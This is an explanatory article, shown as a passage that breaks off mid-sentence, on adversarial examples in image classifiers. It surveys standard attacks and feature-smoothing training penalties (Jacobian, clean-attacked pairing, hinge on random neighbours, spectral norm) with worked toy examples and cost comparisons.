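# Feature-smoothing penalties as a defence against adversarial examples in image classifiers

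## What are adversarial examples and brittle features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. One family of proposed defences adds a feature-smoothing penalty to training. The penalty raises the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, when quantities computed inside the classifier change sharply. In the most direct versions, this means that they change a lot when the picture changes only a little.

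Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were among the first to report adversarial examples. They searched for the small change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found hardly perceptible changes that caused a wrong label. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

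### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 brightness values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.

A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a pattern appears at each position. Intermediate features are the numbers that layers inside the network compute.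 The embedding is the vector of features that reaches the classification head, the final part of the network, which turns the embedding into a class.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses small networks of this design. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and reduces 784 pixel values to an embedding of 16 numbers. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers and an embedding of 64 numbers. The most common head uses the embedding to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

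Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to the gradient.

An attacker can run the same calculation while holding the weights fixed and treating the pixels as variables. The gradient with respect to each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and how quickly. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires access to the network's weights.

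In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, to explain how changes too small to see can add up to a different label. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 increases the sum by 78.4·m. Turning one pixel with a weight of average size from fully black to fully white would move the sum by only m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

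### Norms, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An attack is only meaningful with a limit on how much the attacker may change. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all pixels i

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The attack budget ε is the largest size of change allowed. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to 0.1. An ℓ₂ budget limits the total Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. The same ε allows very different changes in the two norms. On an MNIST image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits changes with an ℓ₂ length of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Neither norm accurately measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make this point in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but use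 both norms because they lack a better measure.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a stated attack finds no alteration within a stated budget that causes a wrong label.

An attack can miss adversarial examples because it can't check every image within the budget. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's true worst-case accuracy. A high figure can result from a robust classifier or from a weak attack, and many published defences turned out to owe their high figures to weak attacks.

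### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM makes the most damaging change possible for a given ε. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a logistic regression model that told threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the images after FGSM with ε = 0.25. In a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging change because the gradient varies along the step, so resisting it is weak evidence that the network is robust.

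Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points within the budget. For several test images they repeated it from 100,000 starting points, and the runs ended at similar loss values, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture was too optimistic in some cases, for reasons that AutoAttack addresses.

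The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Their ℓ₂ version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of class t, or zero if class t already leads. A search over the constant c balances the two terms. The attack works on logits instead of probabilities, and this helps against very confident networks. When the correct class has a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples may lie close by. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker while the vulnerable inputs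 remain.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced several failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
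- the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when a network multiplies all its logits by a constant;
- FAB, which uses gradients to search for a nearby image on the other side of the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only observes the network's outputs, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, so two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same result. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, and an attack designed for a specific defence can still be more effective. AutoAttack has nevertheless become the common standard for comparing defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had already used it to score more than 120 defended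 models.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts, where θ stands for the weights and E for an average over the data:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack and the outer part is ordinary training, so each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates them on the resulting images. Their best MNIST model kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks in their tests, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46%. These are early figures, but they show how much harder it is to defend a classifier of even small photographs than one of digits.

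Adversarial training has to use images from a real attack rather than images with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained on images with each pixel moved up or down by ε at random, the error rate on FGSM images was still 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, whereas an attacker's changes all push the sum the same way. This may also matter for smoothing penalties, because some of them, including the one Khan and colleagues propose, test the network on randomly drawn neighbours instead of searching for the worst one.

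Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack. It may also need more data, and it tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images. These drawbacks are the main reason to look for alternatives.

### Useful, robust and brittle features

An influential explanation of why networks are vulnerable to these attacks is that the attacker exploits signals that really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* for two-class problems, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, which keeps a feature from looking important merely because its numbers are large.

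A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The larger ρ can be, the better the feature predicts the label.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The average is now over the worst case for each image. Even after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to push the feature as far as possible against the true label, the feature still agrees with the label on average.

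A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Such a feature is brittle because it predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse its prediction.

A miniature problem makes the definitions concrete. Suppose that an image contains just two signals and that both labels are equally common.

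- x₁ is +1 or −1, and it matches the label on 90% of images.
- x₂ is 0.1 times the label, so it is +0.1 or −0.1 and always matches.

x₁ is like a clearly visible shape that is sometimes misleading, and x₂ is like a faint texture that never is. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, so they can change each signal by up to 0.2.

The signal x₁ already has variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the attacker can lower this by at most 0.2, to 0.6, so x₁ is robustly useful. The signal x₂ must be multiplied by 10 to reach variance 1. The rescaled feature 10·x₂ equals the label, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible. But the attacker can move x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 on every image with a positive label, and from −0.1 to 0.1 on every image with a negative label, which lowers the usefulness to −1.

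| Classifier decides by the sign of | Usefulness, ordinary images | Usefulness, attacked images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 90% | 90% |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Any classifier with 100% clean accuracy here has 0% robust accuracy, however it combines the two signals. For example, an image with x₁ = +1 and a positive label becomes identical, after the attack on x₂, to an unaltered image with x₁ = +1 and a negative label. A classifier that labels the unaltered image correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one.

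Brittleness also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could move each signal by only 0.05, the rescaled x₂ would keep a usefulness of 0.5 and count as robust. A claim that a feature is brittle is therefore incomplete without a norm and a budget.

The miniature simplifies a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In that model, the reliable signal matches the label on, for example, 95% of inputs, and the brittle signal combines many noisy features, each only weakly related to the label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, at 95%, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy once the ℓ∞ budget is at least twice the average size of the weak features. The miniature is exactly at this threshold, since its budget of 0.2 is twice its brittle signal of 0.1.

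Ordinary training does not favour x₁, because the classification loss falls whenever the network uses a more predictive signal and contains no term for how easily someone could reverse that signal. Real images do not come with a list of signals, but Ilyas and colleagues found experimentally that brittle features carry enough real information for a network to classify ordinary images from them. They did not claim that every adversarial example arises this way, so some attacks might still work even if a defence removed every brittle feature.

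### Measuring how sharply features change

To discourage brittle features through smoothness, one needs a measure of how much a network stretches small differences between images. The Lipschitz constant is the standard one. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. If K is 10, two images that differ by 0.1 can end up at most 1 apart in the output of f.

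In the two-signal problem, the feature x₁ has Lipschitz constant 1 and the feature 10·x₂ has Lipschitz constant 10. Both features take the values +1 and −1, so an attacker has to move either feature by 1 to bring it to zero, where the decision flips. This takes a change of 1 in the image for x₁, but only 0.1 for 10·x₂.

How easily a feature can be reversed depends on its distance from the decision point divided by the stretch, so the Lipschitz constant alone does not determine it. The unscaled x₂ also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it lies only 0.1 from the decision point and is exactly as easy to reverse as when scaled. A function that returns the same output for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but is useless as a classifier.

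The Jacobian describes the same stretching close to one image. It is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. For a network that maps 784 pixels to 16 embedding values it has 16 rows and 784 columns. If J is the Jacobian at image x, then for a very small change δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J·δ

The spectral norm of the Jacobian J is the largest factor by which J can lengthen any δ, so it measures the steepest stretch at that image. For a function with a single output, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, the Lipschitz constant is the largest such local stretch over all possible inputs.

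Khan and colleagues cite a proof that computing that maximum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large ones. An upper bound is easier to compute, because the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For example, if three layers each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2, together they stretch them by at most a factor of 8. The true constant can be far lower than the bound, because successive layers may stretch different directions the most.

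### The idea of the defence

A regulariser is a term that a designer adds to the training loss to favour some property that the classification loss ignores:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalised property counts in training. A familiar example penalises large network weights, on the reasoning that small weights limit how much any input can affect the output. This is a crude defence against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer of an MNIST network, even a λ of 0.0025 left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training images, and smaller values brought no benefit.

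A feature-smoothing penalty applies to the features instead of the weights. The version closest to the definitions above raises the loss when two nearby images end up far apart in the embedding. The brittle signal x₂ separates the two classes by only 0.2, while x₁ separates them by 2, so the network has to multiply x₂ by ten for it to count as much as x₁ in the embedding. This also multiplies the attacker's change by ten. If the penalty discourages that amplification, training should shift the network's reliance from x₂ to x₁. This would lower clean accuracy somewhat, but a small change to the image could not reverse the features the network relies on. The penalty contains no information about which signals are brittle, so the defence depends on brittle signals being the ones that a network has to amplify.

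## How does a penalty stop features from moving when the image changes slightly?

Training can discourage features from moving only if the movement is expressed as a number it can lower. Researchers have mostly done this in three ways. Some penalise the Jacobian, which describes the effect of infinitely small changes to the image on its features. Others penalise the distance between the features of an image and those of its attacked copy. A third group adds random noise to the image and penalises only feature movement above a set limit.

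### Penalising the Jacobian

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, turned to a smoothing penalty after another defence failed. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, to turn attacked MNIST digits back into the originals. It repaired at least 90% of the errors. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form one longer network, and attacking that network took smaller changes to the image than attacking the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself had to be trained to be smooth.

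They borrowed the penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which adds this term to its loss:

λ · ‖∂h/∂x‖_F

Here h is the code and ∂h/∂x is its Jacobian with respect to the pixels. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a change in the pixels, so a low Frobenius norm also limits that factor at that image.

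In a classifier, the ideal version would penalise the Jacobian of the output with respect to the pixels. Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive, so they penalised how fast each layer changes with the layer before it:

loss = Σ over images [ classification loss + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖_F ]

The image is h₀, the outputs of successive layers are h₁, h₂ and so on through to the final output, and each layer has its own penalty weight λⱼ. This penalty limits change from layer to layer, and only indirectly change with the input, but each term has a simple formula. In a fully connected ReLU layer, a unit with a positive total input passes changes on at full strength, and a unit with a negative total input blocks them. The squared norm is therefore the sum of the squared weights leading into the units active for that image. A training step runs the images through the network as usual, adds up the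 layer terms and updates the network's weights to reduce their sum.

The layers' stretches multiply to an upper bound on the total stretch, so lowering every layer's term lowers that bound. But the penalty also penalizes some harmless networks. Suppose two layers each handle a single number. If the first multiplies it by 10 and the second by 0.1, the output moves exactly as far as the input, yet the layer norms add up to 10.1. Two layers that each multiply by 1 have the same overall effect, and their norms add up to 2. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that the layerwise version limits what the network can represent and may miss the best solution to the end-to-end problem. In their MNIST tests, the attack still succeeded on every image, though it needed somewhat larger changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that many stronger attacks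 have appeared since.

Random projection later made the end-to-end Jacobian affordable. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient of a single number with respect to all the pixels, so an exact calculation takes one pass per output. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, that means 1,000 passes in every training step. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports that one random combination of the outputs regularises as well as the full calculation, and that it works somewhat better to penalise the logits than the probabilities. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, then analysed how accurate the shortcut is. If J is the Jacobian of the C logits, and v is a random vector of length 1 with C entries, then

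‖J‖_F² = C · E[ ‖v·J‖² ]

because v has, on average, 1/C of its squared length along each axis. Their training step runs as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images through the network and collect the logits z.
2. Draw a random unit vector v for each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the single number v·z with respect to the pixels. This gradient is v·J.
4. Multiply its squared length by C, average over the batch, and add λ/2 times the result to the classification loss.
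5. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

The last step differentiates a quantity that is already a derivative, which most machine-learning software can do automatically.

An estimate from a single draw is noisy. Suppose a network has two logits and two pixels, and its Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). The true squared norm is 9 + 16 = 25. The draw v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 16 = 32. The estimates average exactly 25 over all directions. Such errors largely cancel in a batch of 100 images, and Hoffman and colleagues found a negligible difference between MNIST networks trained with one draw per image and networks trained with the exact norm. The penalty lowered the Jacobian norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. A conventional penalty on the squared weights lowered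 the norm only to 4.6.

Hoffman and colleagues use an output penalty, since they measure change at the logits. Features inside the network can still move a great deal if later layers cancel the movement. The same estimate works for an embedding, with the embedding in place of z and its dimension in place of C.

The random vector can also have one entry per pixel. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses such a vector u, with independent Gaussian entries, and computes J·u in a single forward pass that carries the derivative along. The average of ‖J·u‖² is again ‖J‖_F². When σ is small, adding the noise σu to the image moves the features by about σJ·u, so the average squared movement is about σ²‖J‖_F². A designer can therefore approximate the Jacobian penalty by comparing the features of an image with those of a noisy copy, without computing any gradient with respect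 to the pixels. Gu and Rigazio knew of a similar link between training on slightly noisy images and the end-to-end penalty, but avoided noise because it takes many passes over the data to average out.

### Pairing each image with its attacked copy

The Jacobian at a clean image describes only the immediate surroundings of that image, and adversarial training may leave it almost unchanged. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, measured the average norm of the Jacobian in MNIST networks. At the original images, it was 0.140 without a defence, 0.141 after adversarial training and 0.032 with a Jacobian penalty. At images altered by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, adversarial training lowered the norm from 0.188 to 0.143, and the Jacobian penalty lowered it to 0.055.

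Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, combined adversarial training with a penalty that spans the gap between the clean and the attacked image. Write x for the clean image, x′ for its attacked copy, y for the correct label and φ for the part of the network that computes the embedding. The loss for one image is

cross-entropy(x′, y) + λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

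As in ordinary adversarial training, each update begins with a PGD attack. Liu and JaJa ran 40 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and five steps with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They then passed the clean and attacked images through the same network and updated the weights on the sum of a cross-entropy term and a distance term. The cross-entropy covers only the attacked image, so the clean image influences the weights only through the distance term, which pulls its embedding towards that of the attacked image as the network learns to classify the latter.

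Adversarial training alone rewards a network for putting the adversarial image x′ on the correct side of the decision boundary, even if its embedding is far from that of the original image x. Liu and JaJa reasoned that a network also trained to keep the two embeddings close will rely on features that the attack cannot change. A related method, adversarial logit pairing, compares the two images' logits instead of their embeddings.

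The penalty uses the unsquared distance between the embeddings, so its gradient stays the same size as they approach each other, whereas the gradient of a squared distance would shrink. PGD searches for the image change that most raises the classification loss, which may not be the change that moves the embedding furthest. The penalty therefore makes the embedding less sensitive to changes that currently fool the network, but it may not reduce sensitivity to other changes that move it a lot until an attack starts to use them.

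### Penalising only the excess stretch

The Jacobian and pairing penalties press on the features however little they already move. But a classifier has to separate its classes, and for that its features must move when the image changes enough. Khan and colleagues therefore leave movement below a limit unpenalised. For each training image xᵢ they draw a neighbour yᵢ by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and they penalise

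Σᵢ [ D(φ(xᵢ), φ(yᵢ))² − L² · d(xᵢ, yᵢ)² ]₊

D is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, d is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L is the requested bound. The brackets [·]₊ replace negative values with zero, which makes this a hinge loss. The term for a pair is zero if the embedding moves at most L times as far as the image. Beyond that point, it grows with the square of the movement, so large violations count much more than small ones.

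Khan and colleagues used L = 0.032, σ = 0.1 and λ = 10 on MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so the squared length of the noise averages 784 × 0.1² = 7.84, and a typical neighbour lies about 2.8 from the original image. The permitted squared movement of the embedding is 0.032² × 7.84 = 0.0080, or a distance of about 0.09.

| Embedding moves by | Stretch ratio | D² − L²d² | Penalty after multiplying by λ |
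|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.029 | −0.0016 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.0064 | 0.064 |
| 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.0320 | 0.320 |

In the first row the penalty has no effect on the weights. A penalty of 0.064 is as large as the cross-entropy loss on an image when the network gives the correct class a probability of 94%. The penalty of 0.32 in the last row is as large as the loss when that probability is 73%. Even a modest excess over the bound can therefore add more to the total loss than the classification error on an image that the network already classifies well.

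At each training step, the program draws one neighbour per image, passes both through the network, adds the hinge terms to the cross-entropy loss and updates the weights, without having to run an attack. It draws new neighbours for every batch, so over many epochs (complete passes over the training images) it tests each image in many directions. Khan and colleagues do not clip the noisy pixels back to the range from 0 to 1, because that would distort the neighbourhoods of images with many fully black or white pixels.

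Random neighbours show how far the features move in a typical direction, but an attacker looks for the direction that moves them most. If the network is roughly linear across the neighbourhood, with Jacobian J, the root-mean-square stretch over random directions in the 784-pixel input is ‖J‖_F/√784, or ‖J‖_F/28. The steepest stretch is the spectral norm of J, which is at least ‖J‖_F/√16, or ‖J‖_F/4, because the embedding has 16 values. The steepest direction therefore stretches distances at least seven times as much as a typical random direction, and up to 28 times as much if all the movement follows a single line in the embedding. The penalty still discourages stretching in the steepest direction, because each random step has a small component along it, but a network that satisfies the requested bound on random neighbours may not satisfy it under attack.

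The balance between the penalty and the classification loss changes during training. On MNIST, Khan and colleagues saw the weighted penalty rise for the first five to ten epochs and then fall. An untrained network maps all images close together, so hardly any pair exceeds the bound at first. As the network learns, it spreads the embeddings out to separate the classes. This also increases the distances between neighbours, which gives the penalty more to correct.

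A hinge can also act on a Jacobian directly. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) study networks whose features evolve by a differential equation, in many small steps that serve as layers. They use the Jacobian at each step to test whether two nearby sets of features would move closer together at a chosen rate, and penalise only the steps where they would not. Because the Jacobians take a lot of computation, they also derive a condition on the weights alone that guarantees the same contraction for certain activation functions, and use it to build a penalty that takes less.

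### Why amplifying a weak signal becomes expensive

The two-signal problem shows how much a penalty rises when a network amplifies a brittle signal. In that problem, x₁ is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images, while x₂ is +0.1 or −0.1 and always matches it. Let a network compute one feature,

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) be the probability that it gives to the positive label. The Jacobian of h is the row (w₁, w₂), and its norm √(w₁² + w₂²) is also the Lipschitz constant. For linear models like this one, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm is the same as a penalty on the squared weights.

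To give h a size of 1, the network needs a weight of 1 on x₁ or a weight of 10 on x₂. The squared-norm penalty is 1 if it uses x₁ and 100 if it uses x₂, the brittle signal. The hinge penalty distinguishes the two even more sharply. With a requested bound of 1, a weight of 1 on x₁ never triggers it, while a weight of 10 on x₂ triggers it for about 94% of random neighbours. The exceptions are neighbours where the noise points almost entirely along x₁.

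The next table gives the weights that minimize average cross-entropy loss under a limit on the Lipschitz constant of h. The attacker again has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | w₁ | w₂ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 9.88 | 90% | 90% |
| 13 | 1.44 | 12.92 | 90% | 0% |
| 20 | 1.27 | 19.96 | 100% | 0% |

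Under a limit of 1, the network relies almost entirely on x₁. Under a limit of 20, x₂ contributes 2.0 to the feature and x₁ only 1.27, so the brittle signal, x₂, determines the classification of every image. Without a limit, training would keep increasing w₂ indefinitely, because x₂ always indicates the correct class. A Jacobian penalty leads to the same solutions as a limit, and a larger λ corresponds to a tighter limit.

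In the row for 13, the reliable signal still decides every ordinary image, so clean accuracy remains at 90%, but the network relies on x₂ enough for the attacker to overturn every correct answer. Robust accuracy falls to zero at a limit of about 12, and clean accuracy does not rise until about 14. A smoothing penalty that is slightly too weak can therefore reduce clean accuracy without adding any robustness against that attacker.

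The calculation also depends on the brittle signal being weak in the norm that the penalty uses. Suppose x₂ is replaced by 100 pixels, each equal to 0.1 times the label. Together they have a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √100 = 1. A weight of 0.1 on each pixel then gives a feature of size 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same as for x₁. Yet an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can still reverse all 100 pixels. A penalty based on Euclidean distance therefore discourages the use of a faint signal in a few pixels, but not of one spread thinly over many, which is the kind that ℓ∞ attacks exploit best. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.2 could not reverse the spread-out signal, so the argument is sounder when the penalty and the attack use the same norm.

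### What later layers can still do

An attack succeeds when the embedding moves far enough to cross the head's decision boundary. A penalty on the embedding limits the movement, but not directly the embedding radius r, the distance that the embedding has to move. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, make this division explicit. They prove that, for a linear head, the smallest successful attack has a Euclidean length of at least

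r / (the steepest stretch of φ near the image)

Training can lower the denominator and still leave the image vulnerable if the head's decision boundary lies close to the embedding. The head can also partly cancel the penalty's effect. In the two-signal problem, a head that multiplied h by ten would turn a limit of 1 into an effective limit of 10, and Yang and colleagues note that a later layer can compensate for any uniform rescaling of the features.

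Khan and colleagues do not use the hinge penalty when fitting two of the three heads in their experiments. They first train the embedding with an ordinary linear head, then freeze it and fit either a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, or a classifier that compares an image's embedding with those of stored examples. The penalty therefore does not control how well these two heads use the smooth embedding.

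Yang and colleagues deliberately leave the head out, because they want features that others can reuse with a new head for a different task. Their penalty acts on weights instead of on images:

(λ/2) · Σ s(W)², summed over the weight matrices of all layers up to the embedding

Here s(W) is the spectral norm of a weight matrix W, or the most it can stretch any vector. The formula comes from simplifying the bound in two steps. The first replaces the largest stretch anywhere near the image with the stretch at the image itself. The second replaces that with the product of the layers' largest stretches, which is an upper bound if the activation function's slope never exceeds 1. Like the layerwise penalty of Gu and Rigazio, this penalty can penalise layers whose steep directions never line up. Training needs no neighbours or attacked images. It estimates each s(W) by repeatedly multiplying a vector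 by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch, and it can spread these multiplications over many weight updates.

Two experiments on where to place the penalty gave seemingly conflicting results, but they tested different kinds of penalty. Yang and colleagues penalised a sum over weight matrices. On MNIST, the smallest successful attacks were larger, and accuracy fell less, when they left the last layer out of the sum. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the logits, and generally got less robustness when they moved the penalty one or two layers earlier. That penalty already covers every layer, so moving it earlier only stops it from constraining the last ones. A sum over weight matrices, however, can fall because one matrix shrinks while the others stay large. Yang and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with four data points, where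 the penalty that included the last layer mostly shrank that layer and failed to control the features.

Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, penalise the Jacobian of every layer's features with respect to the input. They argue that a penalty on the output alone still lets inner layers amplify small changes. That is true, but an attacker trying to change the final label gains nothing from the amplification if later layers reliably cancel it. Their argument matters more when somebody intends to reuse the inner features, or when the cancellation holds at the training images but fails a short distance away.

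### The cost of a training step

Most smoothing penalties avoid the extra passes that adversarial training uses to build its attacks. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per image, and each PGD step adds one more of each. The figures for PGD and the hinge below are counts of passes, while the figure for the Jacobian penalty is measured training time.

| Training method | Cost relative to ordinary training |
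|---|---|
| Jacobian of the logits, one random projection (Hoffman and colleagues) | 1.3 to about 2 |
| Hinge on random neighbours (Khan and colleagues) | up to about 2 |
| Adversarial training, 5 PGD steps | 6 |
| Adversarial training, 40 PGD steps | 41 |
| The same with clean-attacked pairing (Liu and JaJa) | 42 |

According to Khan and colleagues, the hinge requires one additional forward pass. The weight update also has to differentiate through that pass whenever a pair exceeds the bound, so the table allows for a full doubling of computation. Pairing adds little computation to adversarial training, but it doesn't reduce it, because it depends on the same attacks. The layerwise penalty of Gu and Rigazio needs no additional pass in a simple ReLU network, because the weights and the list of active units are already available.

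Jakubovitz and Giryes reduce the computation in another way. They train the network normally and add the Jacobian penalty only in a second phase, so they can also apply it to networks that somebody else has trained. Martnishn and Anderson compute the Jacobians during the forward pass, which takes more computation than their comparison to an ordinary forward pass suggests. The Jacobian they carry from layer to layer has one column per pixel, so for an MNIST image each layer has to process 784 columns instead of one vector.

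Even when each training step takes little computation, the whole run can take a lot if the network needs more steps. Khan and colleagues tested their hinge penalty on Imagenette-160, a set of 9,469 training photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. After 50 epochs, the penalised network reached 65.1% accuracy on held-out images, against 74.7% for the same network without the penalty. They attribute the gap to slower convergence, but they trained every network for the same 50 epochs, so the comparison cannot show whether the penalised network would catch up with longer training.

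## What else can be smoothed: feature maps and the distances between images?

Researchers also call a network smooth when neighbouring values in its feature maps are similar, or when the distances between images of different classes change gradually from layer to layer. A training penalty can encourage either property, but neither by itself limits how far the features move when the image changes, as a Jacobian or hinge penalty aims to do. For example, a feature map in which every value is 1,000 times the image's average brightness is perfectly smooth across positions, but brightening each pixel by 0.01 raises every value in the map by 10.

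### Smoothness across positions in a feature map

The best-known penalty on differences between positions is a defence against stickers. The Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) attack designs black and white stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. The attacker can alter only a small area of the sign and must use printable colours, but can change that area a lot. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) examined the feature maps in the first layer of a traffic-sign classifier and found a spike where the sticker was. Neighbouring values are normally similar, so they looked for ways to train the network to suppress isolated spikes.

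Their main penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. For a feature map F with rows i and columns j,

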